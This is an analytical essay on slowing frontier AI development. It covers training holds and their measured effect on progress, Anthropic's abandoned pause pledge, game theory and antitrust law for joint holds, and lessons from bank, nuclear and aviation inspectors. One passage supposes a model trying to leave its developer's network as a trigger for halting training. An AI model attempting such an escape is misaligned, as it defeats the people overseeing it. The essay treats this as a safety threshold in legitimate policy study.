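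Some figures are much higher, but they don't measure the same thing. The Indian Express reports that, in METR's assessment, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If research sped up by the same factor of two, withholding the newer model for 30 days would set research back 15 days. But the company's models as a whole were improving only about twice as fast as before, so most of the 12-fold gain evidently did not lead to faster progress. Experiments still take time to run, and employees may misjudge their own productivity.

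A company could give safety researchers the new model a month before everyone else. Early access would speed up safety work, while the delay for everyone else would hold back capabilities. This would serve Amodei's purpose better than a hold that stops both.

### Delay to release and delay to capability

If the invented company postpones a model's release to customers by 28 days but lets its staff use the model, capability research is delayed by almost nothing, so *s* in the formula is close to zero. The lost sales may have a small effect, because revenue helps pay for more computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of AI developers' spending, so a month without sales from one model is unlikely to slow research much.

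A later release postpones misuse by customers and gives other people time to prepare their defences. But the critical levels that worry Amodei don't depend on whether anyone outside the company can use the model, so his extra year has to come from delaying capability.

Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of delay. A company that releases less often appears to be slowing down, even if its internal models improve as fast as ever. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate put Anthropic's progress at about 1.7 times its former rate, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Someone who could see only released models might conclude that progress had accelerated little or not at all. An embedded evaluator could tell the two delays apart by looking up when each model finished training and when staff began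 to use it.

### What the measured trends show

If pauses had slowed the field noticeably, public measures of progress might show it. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if every leading developer stopped completely for a month, the year's gain would be 1.2 points smaller. If the whole industry worked at 92% of its usual pace, the yearly gain would fall from 14 points to 12.9.

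Neither change would stand out. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the index score of a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026 runs from 165.2 to 175.0, a range equal to more than eight months of progress. Epoch AI looks for changes in trend with several measures, including its index and METR's time horizon, and it detected the change that came with reasoning models in 2024. But that change more than doubled the index's rate of increase, from six points a year to 14, while the gate in the example would make a difference of 8%.

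The scores from 2026 show how misleading a short run of data can be. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June, and Epoch's data contain no higher score up to 1 September. By late August, just after OpenAI had paused some of its training, the record was about 2.5 points below the trend, or two months behind. This is weak evidence that the pause slowed progress, because the gap between records began weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and there had been two longer gaps in 2024 and early 2025.

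By November, progress had moved ahead of Epoch's earlier trend, despite at least ten halts that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is about six points above the record the trend predicted, or five months ahead of schedule, and near the top of the prediction interval. The halts may still have caused delay, because the score might have been even higher without them.

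METR's time horizon is no better for this purpose. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a complete stop of 28 days would leave the horizon about 20% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and progress at 92% of the normal pace would lengthen the doubling time to 97 days. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval for the model's time horizon ran from five to 40 hours under the standard scoring rule. That range covers three doublings, or nearly nine months of progress, so the uncertainty about a single model is much larger than the effect of a month's pause.

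Progress in everyday research may also be slower than progress on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Most of OpenAI's halts also fell in those months and may have contributed to the gap, but the two explanations can't be separated using these figures.

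METR had much better access at Anthropic, but its estimates still varied widely. Its central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in that period and later paused some of its reinforcement learning. Any slowdown from those halts was smaller than the acceleration from other causes.

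Readers cannot examine those causes closely because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

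This uncertainty affects gates because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether progress has doubled. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could argue that it has or that it hasn't. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

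Better benchmarks alone would not be enough to measure how much delay a pause causes, because companies don't pause at random. They tend to pause when a model is unusually capable or has just done something alarming, which is more likely when progress is fast. Pauses can therefore coincide with rapid progress even if every pause slows the developer down. The effects also appear late, since a pause in July may delay a model that nobody outside the company would have seen until winter. By then the company may have found better algorithms or received more chips, and a rival may have set the next record.

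According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed over time and suggested that developers use this as another way to monitor pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A developer can calculate it before release, which avoids confusing a delayed launch with delayed research. But a company could hold the perplexity of its pretrained models steady and still make them much more capable through post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains.

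The developer's records would make the delay from a hold easier to estimate. An embedded evaluator could note when the hold began and ended, which computers stood idle, which the engineers moved to other work, and which experiments continued. That would give her *H* directly and a reasonable estimate of *s*. After several generations she would also have some idea of *p*, and the company could replace the assumed values in the formula with its own.

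## Whether a developer keeps to its gate when rivals do not

A hold of a few weeks barely changes the field's pace, but it can hurt a company whose rivals keep training. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

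### When a hold pays

Suppose a test gives a developer a reason to stop a run. Let *q* be the chance that the finding is a real failure, *L* what the developer itself would lose from that failure, *v* the cost of a day's delay, and *d* the length of the hold in days. A developer guided only by its own costs will hold if

*q* × *L* > *v* × *d*.

If each day of delay costs $20 million, a 30-day hold costs $600 million. With *q* at 5%, *L* has to exceed $600 million / 0.05 = $12 billion for the hold to be worth its cost. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so a company that expected another failure of that size would keep training.

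This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If a failure would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the total expected loss is 0.05 × $52 billion = $2.6 billion, more than four times the $600 million cost of the hold. But the developer counts only its own expected loss of $100 million, so it carries on. It would make the same decision if the harm to others were $500 billion. Leaders who care about strangers, or who expect a court to make the company pay for the damage, may decide differently.

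The cost of delay also depends on what rivals do. Suppose $5 million of the $20 million is income that arrives a day later, and the other $15 million comes from falling behind competitors. If every rival stops for the same 30 days, the hold costs each company $150 million, and *L* has to exceed only $3 billion.

Ignoring a hold also costs a developer more if the evaluator can publish. In the earlier example, the chief executive of the invented company expected publication to cost $72 million. If delay costs $20 million a day, that is less than the cost of a four-day hold. The power to publish can therefore help protect a short hold, but a long one needs a stronger deterrent.

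### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 policy is the clearest test of whether a company will keep a burdensome promise when its rivals don't do the same. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This meant pausing if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready.

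A footnote to Anthropic's pledge allowed exceptions. GovAI says the 2023 version allowed them only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The pledge therefore depended on what rivals did for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it, but many people still thought it was unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

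In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
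- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic would lose relatively little ground by delaying in either situation, because its rivals would be far behind or taking similar care. In the policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the harder case, where a careless rival is close behind. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves it free not to pause.

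### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. The policy's reasoning is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

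Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In its February announcement, it said the thresholds had been too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused while the evidence was unclear would seem to be raising a false alarm.

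Some of the safeguards were also infeasible in the time available. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model's parameters from state-backed attackers without a pause that might last years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that their models would need this protection within two years.

The old pledge also put pressure on the people who judged the models, because staff knew that declaring a model over the line could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But a two-year pause at $20 million a day would cost $14.6 billion, and the easiest way to avoid that cost is to settle on a lower estimate of *q*. This is a strong argument against letting a company judge its own findings when a long halt depends on them,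 but a weaker one for abandoning the halt, because Anthropic could have let someone else judge.

### The critics' replies

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. They argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They expect a much weaker public reaction if Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

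They became more positive on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding safety goals. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting these replacements.

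Their conclusion is sensible with regard to candour, but Anthropic also gave up a useful check. Under the old policy, it had to invoke an exception to continue without adequate safeguards, and colleagues could have challenged that decision. Now it needs only to explain itself in a Risk Report, and nobody outside the company has to accept the explanation, except when the board and the Trust must approve the report.

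GovAI also points out that a company that blames a collective problem should push for rules that bind everyone. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI doubts that Anthropic has done so. He told followers in November that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and restrict the government's ability to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Bullock was responding to an essay in which Amodei promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. He predicted that Anthropic would oppose such legislation anyway, and the company's lobbying over the coming year will test that prediction.

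### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, and in 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had still not fully defined ASL-4.

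A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that those tests were missing. Anthropic's record of changes dates the decision to drop the promise to 31 March 2025, about two months before the release. The company explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct levels and that the old approach would add unnecessary complexity.

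The missing definition probably did not make Opus 4 more dangerous, since Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. But the company withdrew the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it. Obsolete found that the change was discussed in a marked-up document linked from the version history, but not flagged in the history itself. Anthropic objected that it cannot change its policy at any time, because the board has to approve amendments. Board approval slows changes, but the board is part of the company that made the promise.

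### Six weeks without the rivals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down on its own. It put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to at least January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists further steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety and security work, not for research that makes later models more capable.

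In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The delay shows that a leading developer can wait some weeks while others continue, but it doesn't quite refute him, because no published threshold required it. At the assumed $20 million a day, six weeks would cost $840 million, so either delay costs Anthropic much less than that or its leaders give weight to harm that the company would not have to pay for.

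According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six months to a year. If nobody else slows down, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

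Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous. But a few hours of trading are weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to Amodei's proposals for legislation that would bind Anthropic's rivals.

Those proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build its successor. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own. One would expect this gap if waiting puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too. Amodei also describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop them if they become too burdensome.

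### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can make AI companies more cautious as well as more reckless. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

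There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators within a day, although OpenAI later gave them narrower access. But these practices are a small burden compared with a long hold. A company loses almost no ground by copying a framework, but it gains some by not matching a rival's hold. It is too early to tell whether any rival will match Anthropic's six-week hold.

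Amodei concedes that a company sets a more influential example when it is in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one towards better safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

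Mowshowitz supports risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, but he thinks they have little power to constrain developers. He asks who would decide whether a risk report is good enough, and he suspects that xAI or Meta could satisfy any such requirement on paper if they chose to. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another for its real decisions. Still, he finds that companies often disclose embarrassing and alarming facts in their risk reports, so even weak rules have produced useful information.

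The halts of 2026 fit his view better than Amodei's. Companies stopped for days or weeks, often after an incident made the danger hard to deny. None of these halts is known to have stopped a company's frontier training for many months while its rivals continued.

### Stopping completely, or stopping only release

Some people think a gate is the wrong tool because nobody can reliably judge when to close it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine what a model might do in future, so decisions about individual models are bound to fail. A general ban would avoid this problem because nobody would have to estimate *q*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

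Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would still refuse, his objection to a pause does not depend on China.

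In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

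Developers would find it easier to keep to Musk's idea of withholding only public releases. In the example, a company that held back only a release would lose mainly the $5 million a day in delayed income, because its research would keep up with its rivals'. It would lose more if customers switched to a competitor. However, withholding only the release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

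### China and the case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, telling the public that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also hostile, describing the plan as an attempt to restrain China's AI development and keep Washington dominant. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports both responses.

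Trump's argument is strongest if the first country to reach some level of AI ability gains a lasting advantage. A day's delay would then do little harm while a country was safely ahead but enormous harm just before a rival overtook it, so the size of the lead would matter a great deal. Mowshowitz believes that the United States is further ahead than Amodei thinks and can protect its lead by restricting exports, so it has time for reasonable precautions. Axios reports the opposing concern that freely available Chinese models are closing the gap.

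Support from other American companies is also uncertain. Parekh says Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's September essay within hours. But Outlook India found that Google DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown and that Google's leaders still emphasised acceleration.

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before it called for an industry slowdown in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. These possible motives are a good reason to examine any rule that Anthropic helps to write, but they explain less well why the company would delay its own model, since rivals gain from that delay.

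### Evaluators as a brake or as a permit

Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises to slow down. Others treat outside evaluation as a way to continue development safely. Trump refused a slowdown, yet the White House Accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators. Google DeepMind has launched a double-blind evaluation scheme while continuing to advance capabilities. Karnofsky hopes that companies will adopt more precautions "that don't slow them down", because governments find such precautions easier to require.

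An evaluator's findings can support either purpose. In the earlier example of the 30-day hold, *q* might be 5% before she begins. If she finds convincing evidence that the alarm was false and *q* falls to 1%, the developer has reason to hold only if it could lose more than $60 billion. If she confirms the danger and *q* rises to 60%, a possible loss of $1 billion is enough to justify holding.

An embedded evaluator's overall effect depends on what the company would have done without her. If a training run must pause until someone shows that it is safe, a competent evaluator helps it resume sooner. If the run continues until someone shows that it is dangerous, she can only slow it down or leave its pace unchanged. Developers mostly follow the second rule today, so embedded evaluators are more likely to cause delays than to prevent them.

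Embedded evaluators could weaken political support for binding limits. Westover and Sheffield warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. A legislator who hears that independent experts are inside every company may see less need for a binding limit, even if those experts cannot stop anything. Evaluators could reduce this danger by stating in each report what they did not examine and whether anyone had to act on their findings.

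### How outsiders could make matching holds credible

Two developers might both be better off if both held, yet each might still continue. Suppose each would lose $6 billion from a failure, so its expected loss from continuing is 0.05 × $6 billion = $300 million, and a 30-day hold removes this risk. The other costs are the same as before, and a developer that continues while its rival holds gains a competitive advantage worth $15 million a day. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars.

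| | The rival holds | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds | −150 | −600 |
| The developer continues | +150 | −300 |

The developer does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. But if both continue, each loses $300 million, rather than the $150 million each would lose if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes.

An evaluator inside each company can change the result. Suppose that one developer secretly continues, its evaluator reports this after *t* days, and the rival resumes at once. The cheat gains 15*t* million dollars of ground but still faces its expected loss of $300 million. Cheating then pays only if

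−300 + 15*t* > −150,

which means that *t* has to be more than ten days. Both companies can therefore trust a joint hold if evaluators reliably report a breach within ten days. A full report that appears seven weeks later, as METR's first review of Anthropic's August Risk Report did, would be much too slow. A brief notice that training has resumed would be enough, provided the evaluators can see all the computers on which the company might train.

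Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, a company that expected to lose only $50 million from a failure would rather have everyone continue than join a hold that costs it $150 million. Verification can't persuade such a company, since it would refuse to join even if it trusted its rivals to hold. Google, Meta and xAI have not announced embedded evaluators, so at present nobody could verify a joint hold that included them.

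### Competition law

The features that make a joint hold credible also make it legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint hold takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

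Felstead compares several versions of the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a formal agreement to pause together. A court might condemn it outright as a limit on output.
- Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

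The terms that make an agreement work would be evidence in court that it exists. These terms include the commitment itself, the duty to notify rivals, verification and the penalty for cheating.

Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026) advises developers on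 reducing these risks.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit evaluators are much safer legally, because each company made its promise separately and neither promise limits what the company produces. The risk would grow if each company agreed to hold at its gate only while the other's evaluators confirmed that the other company was holding too. That arrangement would resemble the common auditor in Felstead's comparison.

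In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests the agencies explain when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason. He wants any protection to be narrow, since a few dominant companies could use safety to disguise ordinary collusion. A law that required every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

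## What resident inspectors in banking, nuclear power and aviation can stop

Banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers already work under laws that can force them to stop, and inspectors on their premises check whether they comply. Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic made the same comparison when it let METR in. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

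The table compares METR's position with that of three kinds of resident inspector.

| | Employer | What the inspector may see | Power to stop work | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident examiner at a large US bank | A federal banking agency | Almost any document, meeting or employee | None alone; the agency can issue an order | Federal banking law |
| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The whole plant, without notice | None alone; the NRC can order a shutdown | Atomic Energy Act and the plant's licence |
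| Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing | Designs and test results for the approvals she handles | Can refuse to sign an approval; the FAA can withhold a certificate or ground an aircraft | Federal aviation law |
| METR evaluator at Anthropic | METR | About what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | None | An agreement with Anthropic |

### Examiners inside banks

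The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, had about 720 examiners for the largest national banks in March 2018, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people to supervise each of the eight most important bank holding companies, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*.

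These examiners spend most of their time on the bank's regular reports, some of which arrive daily. They also meet managers and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They mostly judge whether the bank manages its risks well, but they examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer seems inadequate.

Suppose an examiner thinks a trading desk underestimates its possible losses. She writes up the problem, her colleagues review it, and the agency tells the bank to fix it. The desk usually keeps trading in the meantime. If the bank does nothing, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect when the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to lift the order.

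Agencies are often slow to go that far. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action that they never issued. GAO later found that the Federal Reserve lacked "enforceable guidelines" on how banks should be governed and manage risk, which may have delayed action against unsafe practices, the law firm Orrick (2024) reports. A team of international regulators found that the OCC could also wait too long to act while it sought agreement with other regulators, according to American Banker's *OCC Slow to Address Risks Posed by Large Banks*.

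### Whether supervision makes banks safer

The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even when they would not rank among the largest elsewhere. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. A simpler comparison could make supervision look harmful, because regulators pay most attention to the riskiest banks. The banks with more supervision held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, yet they did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

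That result should reassure anyone who fears that inspection will slow an industry down. But it is weak evidence about how much a safety gate would slow AI developers, because a gate makes a developer wait before it trains a model, and bank examiners rarely impose a similar wait on lending.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a case in which supervision weakened. In 1983 a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. Examinations fell sharply, and the associations in that district took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with the condition of the associations, so this is good evidence that the loss of examiners caused the increase in risk-taking. But the examiners worked for a supervisor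 with legal powers, so the study can't show what inspection would achieve without such powers.

### The New York Fed and JPMorgan

Examiners can also recognise a danger and run out of time to pursue it. In 2008 a Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination of JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare money. The New York Fed, which supervised JPMorgan for the Federal Reserve, also planned two examinations of its own, but it carried out none of the three. In 2012 the investment office lost about $6 billion on derivatives. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the case in 2014 and cited two reasons for the missed examinations: competing priorities, and the loss of knowledge when the New York Fed reorganised its supervisory team in 2011.

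David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Fed at its request in 2009 and reported that staff often deferred to banks and hesitated to raise concerns with their superiors. A former examiner later sued, claiming that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change findings critical of Goldman Sachs. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the suit was dismissed. It is therefore weak evidence of capture, which GAO defines as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of the interested parties' actions.

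For METR's six evaluators, the JPMorgan case is probably the more useful warning. The New York Fed had the legal right to examine the office and had identified it as a risk, but it did not carry out three planned examinations because other work took priority.

### Nuclear inspectors and Davis-Besse

The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They are federal employees with an office on site, and the operator must give them immediate access. An inspector who finds a problem reports it to the NRC, which can order an immediate shutdown. In March 1987 the agency shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

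Often a reactor has to stop without an order, because the plant's licence states when it must. The licence for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for example, allowed no leakage through the metal that holds in the reactor's cooling water. If the operator found such a leak, it had to begin shutting down within hours. An inspector who could prove the leak did not have to prove that it was dangerous. For the invented AI company, the equivalent would be a licence that required training to stop whenever the model tried to leave its network in more than 1% of tasks.

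Davis-Besse also shows how such a rule can fail. In 2001 the NRC learned of cracks at similar reactors and asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown. NRC staff suspected a leak and drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through some 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water.

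The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the operator a financial loss had strongly influenced the delay. The agency also seemed to have set itself an "unreasonably high burden" by demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. So in practice, the NRC no longer required a plant to be shown safe to keep running. GAO reported in 2004 that inspectors had known of warning signs, including acid deposits and clogged filters, but had not recognised what they meant.

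The NRC had the legal power to keep the plant closed for two years, until March 2004, but it used that power only after workers had found the hole by chance.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets some manufacturers' employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff. An authorised employee can refuse to sign an approval, which is more power than METR has over a training run, but her manager at Boeing still influences her pay and career.

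In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published these figures in its 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular approval, but it does show that many employees with the power to object feared the consequences of using it.

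The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased the most MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

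A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, for 20 months.

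In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses for this work and forbids managers to interfere with them. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. That limit resembles the pacing Amodei wants for AI, because Boeing could keep building planes but could not exceed the limit until the FAA was satisfied with its safety controls.

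### Whether rotation prevents capture

Bank regulators rotate examiners because people who work with a bank for years may start to adopt its views. The OCC moves its lead examiners to a different large bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no such rule for the case managers who oversee large banks when GAO examined it in 2024. Case managers who stay with one bank for a long time "risk developing close relationships with institution management", according to GAO, quoted in Banking Dive.

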